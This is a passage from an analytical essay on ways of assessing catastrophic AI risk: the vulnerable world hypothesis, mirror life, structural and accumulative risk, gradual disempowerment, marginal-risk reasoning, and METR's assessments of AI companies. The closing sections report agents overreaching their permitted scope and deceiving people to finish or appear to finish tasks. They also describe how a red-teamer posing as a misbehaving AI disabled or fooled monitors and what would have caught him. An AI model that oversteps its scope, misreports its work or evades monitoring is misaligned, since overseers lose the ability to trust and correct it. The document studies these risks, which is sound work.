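4. Guardrails on individual AI systems won't hold once many groups can build such systems.
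5. Institutions may not adapt quickly enough to make up for this.
6. The fundamental danger is therefore the power that ASI confers, whether or not any one system is aligned.

Nielsen's example of dual use is quantum mechanics, which led to semiconductors and much of modern molecular biology but also to nuclear weapons. He doubts that people could have had the benefits without the weapons. He illustrates the importance of skill with Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that had over 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s. Its leaders wanted to bring about the apocalypse and ran chemical and biological weapons programmes. They killed dozens of people and harmed thousands, far fewer than they had hoped. Nielsen worries that ASI would supply the competence such groups have lacked.

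Much of the argument depends on the fourth premise. Nielsen cites a 2023 study by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who found that a few hundred dollars of further training made an openly available model far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic pathogen. He also expects armies, open-source groups and people who value uncensored truth to reject the limits that companies put on consumer products.

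But Esvelt and colleagues could retrain the model because they had its weights. Their result doesn't show that outsiders could do the same to Astra, whose weights OpenAI has not released. For the premise to hold, someone has to release or steal comparable weights, or build a comparable model without safeguards. That seems likely to happen eventually, but the timing matters a great deal because any delay gives people time to prepare.

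Nielsen accepts that societies have usually coped by letting people innovate and fixing problems as they appeared. Governments dealt with the hole in the ozone layer this way, and he expects the approach to work for AI in the short term. But he worries that abilities sometimes jump. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. His mistake shows that a well-informed person can be badly wrong about a new technology, but it is weak evidence that institutions will be too slow next time.

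Nielsen argues that if the danger is the power itself, alignment research hastens the arrival of dangerous abilities, because making AI systems more controllable also makes them more useful and profitable. He doesn't deny that AI might escape human control, but he thinks treating this as the central question leads people who find it implausible to dismiss the whole danger, and many who take it seriously to work on the wrong problem.

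Nielsen also considers a sceptic's objection that his real worry is scientific ingenuity used for destruction, not ASI, and he agrees. He thinks ASI matters because it could rapidly uncover recipes that people might otherwise take centuries to find, or never find. He would have the same concern about anything else that greatly increased human ingenuity, and he says so about proposals to enhance the human brain. An analyst who accepts this has no reason to focus only on AI models.

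### Fire codes and safe matches

In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) asks how vulnerable the world is at a given time, rather than whether it is vulnerable. In 1900, the great powers could cause enormous destruction but couldn't threaten humanity's survival. By 1960 they plausibly could, using a sizeable fraction of the world's resources. Nielsen thinks bioengineering has now plausibly put world-changing destruction within reach of smaller groups using far fewer resources. Analysts can try to track the degree of vulnerability from year to year, which they can't do with a hypothesis about everything the urn might contain.

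Nielsen compares AI safety to fire safety. People guard against fire with fire-resistant materials, building codes and early detection systems, rather than by putting guardrails on matches. As of 2014, the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety. Nielsen calls the equivalent work for AI "external alignment", which means making the world outside the AI system safe.

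Evo 2, a model of DNA from the Arc Institute, shows why he distrusts the alternative. Its developers trained it on about 128,000 genomes but left out viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. As intended, the model is very bad at generating viruses that infect humans, so a test of the released version would be reassuring. But anyone can download the model and its training code, and the developers warned that further training might undo the precaution. Companies also have a legitimate reason to train it further, because gene therapy uses viruses that can enter human cells and avoid the immune system.

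Nielsen doesn't expect the market to supply enough safety by itself. The market works well in aviation, where crashes are immediate and visible and passengers stop buying tickets. Airline deaths per passenger have fallen by a factor of about 50 in 50 years. It did badly with asbestos and air pollution, where the harm took decades to appear or fell on other people. He expects many harms from ASI to resemble these, and to arise from collective progress in ways that can't be attributed to any single actor. If he is right, holding each developer responsible for its own model will not address much of the danger.

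Like Bostrom, Nielsen thinks some surveillance is necessary, but he wants limits that don't depend on trusting whoever runs it. One idea is to encrypt orders for synthetic DNA so that a computer can check them for dangerous sequences without revealing the rest. He admits that nobody yet knows how to build a whole system this way.

### Mirror bacteria

Bostrom's glass-and-battery bomb is imaginary, but biologists have recently analysed a possible black ball, the mirror bacterium, in detail. Many of the molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed. Known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. None exists, and evolution couldn't produce one from ordinary life by small steps, but scientists might eventually build one.

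In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) argued that scientists should not make mirror bacteria. According to JCVI, an American genomics institute, the paper had 38 authors in nine countries and came with a technical report of about 300 pages. Some of the 38 had hoped to make mirror bacteria themselves, and most had at first doubted that there was a serious danger.

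Common bacteria such as *E. coli* can live on nutrients that have no handedness, so Adamala and colleagues argue that mirror versions could too. Such nutrients are available in many natural environments and inside possible hosts. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by molecular shape, so they might fail to respond to mirror bacteria. Viruses that normally kill bacteria couldn't infect mirror bacteria, and many predators might be unable to consume them. Antibiotics and resistant crops could protect some people and places, but nobody could deploy them across the biosphere. Adamala and colleagues therefore could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

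The direct evidence comes from mirror molecules, since there are no mirror organisms to study. Experiments show, for example, that mirror proteins resist the cutting that lets immune cells display fragments of an invader, and that they don't reliably trigger antibodies. The claim that mirror organisms could cause a global catastrophe is an inference from such results. KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни* ("The danger of mirror life") reports that British scientific advisers noted that reversed molecules might help a bacterium evade the immune system but also make it harder for the bacterium to infect ordinary cells.

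To judge how near the danger was, Adamala and colleagues examined separate lines of research that could be combined. Chemists can now make mirror DNA or RNA about a thousand letters long, as well as large working mirror proteins. Other scientists are trying to build ordinary cells from non-living parts. If they succeed, and chemists can make mirror versions of all the parts, someone could assemble a mirror bacterium in the same way. Adamala and colleagues judged this to be at least a decade away and to require large investments. *Biological risk from the mirror world*, a commentary on the paper, estimates that it is decades away at the current pace because the field is small and poorly funded, but explicitly excludes any acceleration from AI. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* describes AI as one of the things now bringing it closer.

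The *Science* paper doesn't mention AI, and its recommendations don't require naming a model or predicting whether AI would help. It recommends that funders refuse to support work aimed at creating mirror bacteria, that nobody make a complete mirror genome or the full set of mirror proteins, and that authorities consider monitoring purchases of key materials. These steps would hinder both a team of expert chemists and an amateur with a very capable chatbot.

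Smith's *Opening remarks* (2025) to a workshop at the US National Academies listed a 1992 letter to *Science* warning that mirror life would have built-in immunity to attack from normal life, and a similar 2010 warning in *WIRED*. But serious action came only after the detailed analysis of 2024. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders have since said they won't pay for research aimed at creating mirror life, and that the scientists behind the warning don't believe anyone is now actively pursuing mirror bacteria.

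Work on formal rules is less advanced. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace is convening an international group to recommend policies to governments and scientific institutions. NTI's *Risky Business* proposes that suppliers check who is buying critical materials and some AI-enabled design software. *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026* lists more planned meetings with African science academies and an American commission on biodefence. For now, the restraint depends mainly on voluntary decisions by researchers and funders. It has also been easy so far, because they have agreed not to make something that nobody can make yet.

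### Steering technology and preparing for it

The response to mirror life is an example of differential technology development, which means slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones. Bostrom points out that this can help even if people eventually invent everything that is possible, because the order of invention matters. A vaccine is much more useful if it exists before the pathogen does. Bostrom would discourage cheaper ways of enriching uranium and speed up the detection of disease outbreaks.

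Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea in *Differential Technology Development* (2022), which distinguishes technologies that make another technology safer, technologies that defend against its effects, and substitutes that give the same benefit with less risk. Chemical synthesis is a clear example of a substitute in mirror biology, because drug makers can use it to produce mirror molecules without a living mirror cell. Adamala and colleagues therefore proposed no new restrictions on research into those molecules.

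Steering makes sense only if we have some idea of which technologies are dangerous before they exist, as Bostrom admits. It also costs money that private firms have little reason to spend, because everyone benefits from clean air or outbreak monitoring whether or not they paid for it. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, suggests considering an "AI danger tax", similar to a carbon tax, so that companies bear some of the cost of the risks they create.

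Society can still prepare for the effects of a technology when it fails to steer its development. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi and colleagues argue that restricting access to dangerous AI becomes harder as more developers learn to build it, and recommend measures to avoid harmful uses, defend against them and repair the damage. The policy researcher Helen Toner (2025) calls the time between the first appearance of a dangerous capability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During that time, defenders can fix software, improve DNA screening or stockpile medicines.

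Testing particular models has a role in trend-level work because an adaptation buffer begins when the first model acquires a capability, and someone has to notice when that happens. AISI's test of Mythos Preview identified that moment for attacks on small company networks, though it could not show how long the buffer would last. GPT-5.5 soon matched the result, which meant that a second company had the ability, but not that everyone did.

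### Objections and replies

A warning about technology in general can leave nobody responsible for acting on it. OpenAI's threshold for Astra specified when one company should add safeguards, while Bostrom's larger remedies need a kind of global authority that doesn't exist. Nielsen would answer that some dangers don't come from any single actor, and that pretending otherwise doesn't help. The mirror-life paper is a better answer, because it began with a broad technological danger and ended with requests to particular funders and suppliers.

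The success of the moratorium on mirror life may be hard to repeat. Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* identifies five conditions that made it hold: scientists agreed that the harm would be uncontainable, no commercial money had been invested, the field was small, no state was trying to create mirror life first, and the pioneers were willing to abandon their own work. Advanced AI clearly fails the conditions about money and competing states, so a trend-level analyst who wants to slow it down has a much harder job than Adamala and colleagues had.

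The vulnerable world hypothesis is also very hard to refute before a catastrophe. If each invention independently had a one in a thousand chance of being a black ball, a civilisation could make a hundred inventions and still have about a 90 percent chance of avoiding one. A good record so far is therefore weak evidence against rare dangers. Nielsen suspects that the world is vulnerable, but admits that he can't prove it and that an acquaintance of his can't prove the opposite. He compares the dispute to climate science in the early twentieth century, when Svante Arrhenius and Knut Ångström reached opposite conclusions from simple models. Better models and observations eventually settled that question, but he concedes that ASI may be harder to predict than the atmosphere.

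Claims about a particular technology are easier to test than the general hypothesis. Researchers can study how mirror molecules interact with the immune system without building a bacterium, and Adamala and colleagues invited critics to produce contrary evidence. The general hypothesis is useful for deciding where to look but a poor basis for deciding how much freedom to give up. Bostrom says the strength of his argument for surveillance and global governance is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true, and nobody has a reliable estimate of that probability.

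Another difficulty is that AI could take control without inventing any weapon. Companies and governments might gradually put AI systems in charge of power grids, factories and robots much like today's, until the systems could cut people off from what they need to live. Nielsen replies that loss of control is a special case of the vulnerable world, with ASI itself as the recipe for ruin. This stretches the idea, because his recipes are supposed to be cheap and simple, and handing over an economy is neither. The danger fits Bostrom's Type-2b vulnerability better, since each firm may gain by delegating a little more while the combined result is disastrous. Even so, whether those systems would turn against people depends on what they are like, so alignment research might help where controlling access to dangerous materials wouldn't.

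Well-behaved AI might also prevent dangerous discoveries. People foresaw the nuclear chain reaction before anyone had discovered fission, and biologists recognised the danger of mirror life at least a decade before anyone could create it. A superhuman system should be even better at foreseeing such dangers, and its developers could train it not to pursue technologies that human institutions can't handle. This is a serious reply to Nielsen's claim that alignment misses the main problem, because an aligned system would then provide protection as well as power.

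But Szilard's foresight did not prevent the atomic bomb. His warning helped persuade the American government to build it before Germany could. An aligned AI system could refuse to help, as a cautious physicist could, but a rival state might then use a less cautious system. To prevent that, the aligned system would have to stop other people's systems, which would require much the same power to watch and intervene that makes Bostrom's Panopticon so dangerous.

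## The case for tracking harms that build up across many systems

Analysts who test AI models or look for dangerous inventions are mostly searching for a single thing that could cause a catastrophe. Other researchers think many AI systems and the institutions that use them could together cause one, even if no single system would be alarming by itself. Finding such a danger requires adding up harms and studying how they make each other worse.

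### Structural risk

People often divide the risks of AI into misuse, in which someone uses a system to do harm, and accidents, in which a system behaves in ways its makers didn't intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, added a third category, structural risk, in which a technology changes people's situation so that even careful, well-meaning people make dangerous choices. This can happen when nobody misuses the technology and it works as designed.

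Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. Interlocking timetables meant a country had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent account, this helped turn a crisis into a very large war, although historians debate how much the railways mattered. AI could have a similar effect on nuclear deterrence if it made missiles and submarines easier to find, as in Bostrom's Cold War example. A resulting war might not involve any AI weapons.

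Competition also affects how people build AI. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone after engineers had switched off its emergency brake. Commentators at first blamed the vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. Better tests of the vision system wouldn't have revealed the disabled brake or the engineers' reasons for disabling it.

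Analysts who study misuse or accidents usually ask how to change one person's behaviour, by stopping a malicious person or making an engineer more careful. Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume that, in many situations, such a change would leave the risk about the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. They therefore propose remedies that apply to everyone at once, such as domestic regulation, legal liability and international treaties.

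Structural risks can also be accidents, as the Uber crash was. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post sympathetic to the concept, acknowledges that a category of risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries. The term "structural" can also seem to excuse people. In a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah wrote that it suggests to him that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong, whereas people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. But an analyst can say that competition made Uber's decision more likely and still hold Uber responsible for it.

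### Two paths to an existential catastrophe

A single crisis could be enough to create structural risk, but the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh is concerned with structural risk that builds up over time. Her paper *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts two hypotheses. On the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event causes human extinction or a decline from which humanity can't recover. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's resilience, or ability to absorb a shock, until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

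| | Decisive path | Accumulative path |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One superintelligent system with harmful goals | Many AI systems that each cause local disruption |
| Spread | Rapid, through nearly every part of society | Through particular groups of institutions, whose problems then aggravate one another |
| Final event | The system's own actions | A trigger that a more resilient society might have survived |
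| Oversight that Kasirzadeh proposes | Central control of advanced AI development, similar to nuclear non-proliferation | A network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share what they find |

She illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, convincing fakes have made it hard to tell what is true, and insecure household devices have given attackers a way into critical networks. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Unstable financial markets crash, people who no longer trust the news turn on one another, and governments busy with crises at home fail to coordinate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

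Cutting the power on three continents is not the modest disturbance that Kasirzadeh says could be enough once society is fragile. Most people would call it a catastrophe in any year, and an evaluator testing whether models can attack power grids would be looking for this danger. The scenario is better at showing how earlier damage could prevent recovery than at showing that small harms are enough by themselves.

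For this path, she wants monitoring like the kind financial regulators use to track risks to the whole banking system. The monitors would have to count AI incidents, track how the effects in one sector compound those in another, and look for early signs that accumulated damage is approaching a critical threshold. She does not specify where those thresholds are.

### AI as a risk factor

AI could also contribute to an existential catastrophe that has a different immediate cause. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) uses Ord's term "existential risk factor" for a situation or event that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or reduces our ability to respond to one. The usual example is a great-power war, which might not itself threaten humanity's survival but could lead the countries involved to develop or use weapons of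 mass destruction.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that AI already acts in this way by changing the balance of power between states, companies and citizens, and by affecting the security of information. Their argument doesn't require human-level AI. For example, if American and Chinese leaders believe they are in an AI race, they may cooperate less, take fewer safety precautions and spend more on autonomous weapons. This can happen even if both sides are wrong about each other's intentions.

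Large technology companies can also make it harder for states to govern. In 2021, the Australian government proposed making platforms pay for the news they carry. Facebook restricted what Australian news outlets could do on its site, and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country, before they reached an agreement with the government. The dispute was over money, but a government might face similar pressure if it tried to regulate something more dangerous.

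The two researchers note that AI could also help people deal with existential risks, and they don't try to estimate the net effect. They make a good case that these pathways exist, but they don't show that AI has raised the total risk.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a path to catastrophe that doesn't require a war, cyberattack or other trigger. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. About 60 percent of American national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. Citizens influence these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also have influence because they are needed, since a government that depends on productive taxpayers and loyal soldiers has a reason to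 keep them reasonably content.

If AI can do most of this work better and more cheaply, that reason weakens. Firms that keep humans in charge of decisions may lose to firms that don't. A state that taxes AI profits instead of wages may come to resemble a "rentier state", which relies on income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to its citizens. An automated force might obey an order to fire on a crowd that human soldiers could refuse. These changes could happen without any AI system seeking power or disobeying anyone, so making each system do what its owner wants wouldn't prevent them.

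Kulveit and colleagues argue that if governments taxed AI companies and gave everyone an income, they would shift the problem rather than solve it. People would depend on the state for their income, while the state would no longer depend on them for revenue. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture.

Disempowerment could be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people remain comfortable and may even get richer, but have less and less say over the economy and the government. In absolute disempowerment, people can't meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Chin maps a similar pathway, in which widespread use of AI leads to job losses that leave people unable to afford to survive, and concludes that much of the risk management would have to happen downstream, in how society adopts AI and provides for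 people.

The comparison with oil states supports only a tendency. Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and is still a democracy, although it still taxes its workers. The argument is strongest if AI replaces people in nearly every role at once, because people who remain essential in one area can use that position to protect themselves in others.

### How small risks add up

Suppose twenty AI systems each have an independent 0.5 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe. A regulator examining any one system might find that risk acceptable. But the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − 0.995^20, or about 9.5 percent. Over ten years, if nothing changes, it is about 63 percent.

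Real systems are unlikely to be independent, because many products run on the same few foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that other software builds on. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues warn in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that such a monoculture can produce correlated failures. They compare it to the Meltdown and Spectre attacks, which created security risks on a huge scale because so many computers used processors based on Intel and ARM designs.

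In the extreme case, all twenty systems share one flaw and either fail together or not at all. The yearly chance of any catastrophe then falls from 9.5 percent to 0.5 percent, but all twenty happen at once. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much damage society can absorb. Suppose each failure is serious but survivable, and three or more in the same year would cause a collapse. The yearly chance of collapse is about 1 in 7,500 if the failures are independent and 1 in 200, or about 37 times as high, if they always occur together.

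One failure could also make others more likely, and this kind of dependence matters most for the accumulative hypothesis. Suppose the first failure damages shared infrastructure and raises each of the other nineteen systems' chance of failing to 5 percent over the following year. The chance that at least two more fail is then about 25 percent, and the yearly chance that a collapse begins is a little over 2 percent. Someone who tested the twenty systems separately, while everything around them was working, would have estimated a 0.5 percent chance of failure for each and missed the interaction.

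Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, criticised the first version of Anthropic's safety policy, from 2023, for a similar omission. The policy defined a catastrophe as devastation that an AI model directly caused and would not have happened without it. She argued that several models, each below the threshold for catastrophic risk, might together exceed it. An attacker could combine models that are individually safe, or automation in many sectors could do cumulative damage. The word "directly" also excludes indirect causes, such as an AI arms race that makes war more likely.

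Limiting the risk from each system doesn't limit the total risk unless someone also counts the systems. To keep the combined yearly risk from twenty independent systems below 1 percent, each would have to stay below about 0.05 percent. With two hundred systems, the limit would be about 0.005 percent. No developer controls how many systems its rivals release. Kasirzadeh suggests building simulators to predict what happens when models interact, but warns that the results might not carry over to the real world and shouldn't be the only safeguard.

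### Marginal risk and its moving baseline

Instead of estimating the total, an analyst can estimate marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues do this for the intentional misuse of open models, whose weights anyone can download, and compare them with closed models or existing technologies such as web search. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of their method:

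1. Specify the threat model.
2. Analyse the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Analyse the defences that already exist.
4. Give evidence of the marginal risk from releasing the weights.
5. Analyse how hard it would be to defend against that added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The method is useful because a frightening answer from a chatbot isn't evidence of added danger if a search engine would have given the same answer. It also explains some disputes, because researchers who seem to disagree about a danger have often analysed different steps. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed studies of seven kinds of misuse and found that most had not clearly assessed marginal risk. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools. It adds that a comparison made at release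 can't show how much harm a model will do later, because users can retrain it and weaken its protections.

Kapoor and colleagues expected marginal risk to change as models and defences improved. In February 2024, they cited the automated discovery of software flaws as an example of low marginal risk. Astra is a closed model, but its discovery of previously unreported flaws in V8 shows how quickly such a judgement can go out of date.

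Each new model also becomes part of the baseline for judging the next. As with the ten successive models described earlier, small increases compound, and twelve increases of 10 percent would make the risk about 3.1 times as large. Competition can make the problem worse. Suppose two companies offer models that would help an attacker equally. If either withdrew its model, the attacker would use the other, so each company can truthfully say its marginal contribution is close to zero. Together, however, they are responsible for all the help the attacker gets.

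An analyst can avoid this by keeping the baseline fixed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does so in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which concerns work that would otherwise require a world-leading specialist. "Otherwise" here could mean, for example, in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The drawback is that a fixed baseline resembles people's actual alternatives less and less over time.

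Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, lets Anthropic, under certain conditions, use marginal risk to justify going ahead. The company reasons that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful rivals continued. But it must still acknowledge when it thinks a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds relatively little to the risk from everyone's AI systems.

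If Anthropic judges that the industry-wide risk is high and relies partly on a marginal argument, it must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how this affected its assessment, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Approval from the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy is normally enough for a risk report. When the marginal argument plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also explicitly approve the report.

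These conditions make it harder for the company to rely on a marginal argument without anyone noticing, but they don't stop total risk from growing. Every developer could adopt the same rules, disclose everything, get its board's approval and still add another 10 percent. The policy defines the argument in terms of risks that other AI systems "unavoidably" pose, but a rival's risk may be unavoidable for one company and still avoidable for a government that can restrict all the companies.

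### Can anyone show that harms are accumulating?

Kasirzadeh accepts that nobody yet has a good way to quantify accumulative risk, because the harms interact over long periods and in ways that are hard to model. She answers the objection that her hypothesis is too complex to be useful by arguing that the complexity is an advantage, since it reflects how society works and shows what to monitor. This is a good reason to collect data, but it doesn't help a government decide how much to spend on this danger rather than another. She also says there is no inherent reason to think the accumulative path is less plausible than the decisive one, but both could still be very unlikely.

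Another objection is that almost any harm could count as a contributor. Misinformation, unemployment and energy use all weaken society in some way, and a list that includes everything is no help in setting priorities. Kasirzadeh replies that not every social harm has existential implications, and that she means only the critically significant ones. One way to test for significance is to treat each harm as a risk factor and estimate how much it raises the probability of catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI rivalry raises the chance of a great-power war this decade from 10 to 12 percent, and that such a war raises the chance of an existential catastrophe by one percentage point. The rivalry then adds 0.02 percentage points, or 1 in 5,000, to the chance of existential catastrophe. Anyone who calls a harm a contributor should at least be able to say which probability it changes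 and roughly by how much. Harms for which nobody can do this should get lower priority.

The hardest objection to answer is that societies recover. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. But the pandemic is evidence for both sides, because it spread worldwide and economies then largely recovered.

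In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, includes only feedback that makes things worse and treats people as onlookers. People have organised against disruptive technology, from the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812 to the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. He also doubts that disempowerment would be global, because the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions and are already adopting AI in different ways.

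His criticism is fair about emphasis but somewhat overstated. Kasirzadeh's diagram of the accumulative path includes partial recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and propose ways to strengthen democratic control. They would reply that resistance has worked because employers and governments needed the people resisting. Screenwriters, for example, have leverage in a strike only while studios can't replace them. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether people will organise before they lose that leverage.

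Jedlička thinks that serious conflict could break out between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people it has displaced, and that the mere expectation of very advanced AI could provoke it. Such a conflict could be a risk factor in Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's sense.

A simple model shows why the rate of recovery matters. Suppose AI-related disruptions do 5 points of damage to society each year, and society collapses at 40 points. If it repairs a quarter of the existing damage every year, the total levels off at 20 points and society never collapses. If it repairs only a tenth, the total would level off at 50, so society collapses in the sixteenth year, when the damage passes 40. An analyst who only counted incidents couldn't distinguish the two cases, because the yearly harm is the same in both.

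The most useful data would therefore include how long institutions take to recover from comparable shocks. If hospitals, banks or election authorities took longer to recover after each AI-related failure, and failures in one sector more often led to failures in another, that would support Kasirzadeh's hypothesis. Steady or shorter recovery times would count against it. Regulators could also record how many essential services depend on the same few models, which would indicate how likely those services are to fail together.

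For gradual disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking:

- workers' share of national income, and AI's share as a separate category
- the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make, and how much money they spend without supervision
- the proportion of widely consumed content that people create
- the complexity of legislation, and the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security forces
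- how well voting and other democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes

No single measure would be conclusive. Workers' share of income could fall while citizens kept firm control of their government and received a generous share of the profits. It would be more worrying if workers' share fell, the state then relied less on taxing wages, and it later became less responsive to voters. Seeing this sequence in several countries would support the proposed mechanism, especially if it didn't occur in countries that adopted AI more slowly. If voters kept their influence even where AI did most of the work, that would be evidence against the mechanism.

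Kulveit and colleagues say that researchers still need a way to distinguish AI that helps people do more from AI that displaces their influence. If managers accept an AI system's recommendations 95 percent of the time, the system may be a good adviser, or the managers may have stopped making decisions themselves. An auditor could find out which by putting deliberate mistakes in some recommendations and counting how many the managers catch.

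## The case for assessing companies and the industry at intervals

Analysts can't add up the risks from systems they don't know exist. In July 2026, Anthropic finished training a model known outside the company only as Model 2. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Models 3 and 4 followed by October, and that all three were still unreleased in early November. Meanwhile, Anthropic's staff were using its internal models to develop better ones. An analyst who waited for a public release would not have assessed any of the three by then.

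Developer-level analysts reassess a company every few months, whether or not it has released anything. This approach is newer than model testing, and much of the experience with it comes from one evaluator, METR, and one company, Anthropic.

### Risk before release

*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a January 2025 post listed in METR's *Updates*, gives the basic argument in its title. Inside the company, a new model may write code for its successor, run experiments and work on systems that no customer can reach. Someone could also steal it. A review at release comes after much of this has happened, and a model the company never releases may not get one. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, but a shelved model can still do work for its developer.

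A review of the model alone would also miss much of what determines the risk. The danger from an agent inside a company depends on which systems it can change, who reads its logs and how quickly staff could shut it down, so two companies could run the same model and face very different risks. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic judged that customers' use of its models was less likely than its own use to lead to catastrophic harm from the main kinds of misalignment it considered.

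The argument is weaker for misuse. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon can't query an unreleased model without stealing it or working for the developer, so release is a sensible time to assess how much the model would help. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) similarly limits its claim to risks from misalignment, for which it calls periodic assessment of a company much more promising than assessing one model at release.

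### Four companies in one month

METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes a plan to assess each company "as an entity" and combine the results into a public assessment of the whole industry. METR began a pilot in February 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and published its first Frontier Risk Report in May. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and shared non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast its models were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, asked what it could disclose, and then wrote the public report.

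METR assessed whether agents inside these companies could start a rogue deployment by sorting the evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

To assess the agents' means, METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own infrastructure. The agents did best on projects where they could easily check their progress, such as searching for software flaws or rebuilding an existing program without seeing its code. They could complete work on such projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do, all of which a rogue deployment would need.

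To assess motive, METR relied mostly on what agents had already done. It collected incidents from system cards, its own tests and the companies' private reports, and scored each one for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its permitted scope) and deceptiveness (what it did to hide this). Agents facing hard tasks routinely overreached or deceived people to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. It gave little weight to tests designed to measure a model's tendencies. This partly avoids the problem of models recognising when they are being tested, but it leaves METR dependent on the companies to notice and report incidents.

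To assess opportunity, METR examined the companies' safeguards. One of its researchers spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read his or her notes and brainstorming. The most advanced models had to reason in ordinary language to do hard tasks, so the companies could read the equivalent of those notes. METR inferred that it would be very hard for current models to disable the monitors.

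Overall, METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make it highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. This conclusion depends partly on the companies' ability to investigate and respond, which no test of a model measures. However, a company's board might reasonably want to know whether "plausibly" meant 5 percent or 50 percent.

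METR acknowledged the limits of the pilot. Any company could have withdrawn before approving the use of its non-public information, and METR would not have told the public. Companies could also redact or anonymise this information, and METR mentioned this only when it judged the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions. METR avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly because its work depends on good relationships with the companies. A reader commenting on the summary concluded that METR depends on the companies more than they depend on it.

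For its next exercise, METR studied only Anthropic. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR analysed internal data and interviewed staff over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Studying one company instead of four gave METR more detail, but it could no longer say much about the industry.

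That October, METR also proposed a standard way to do such assessments. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* divides the work into three questions:

- Alignment: what do a developer's internal incidents show, and could its training be suppressing evidence of something worse?
- Control: could internal agents do serious harm without anyone catching them?
- Research acceleration: how much is AI speeding up the growth of the company's capabilities?

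The first two questions roughly correspond to motive and opportunity. Assessors can also use the answer to the question about acceleration to estimate how soon the other two answers will be out of date.

### A company's reports on itself

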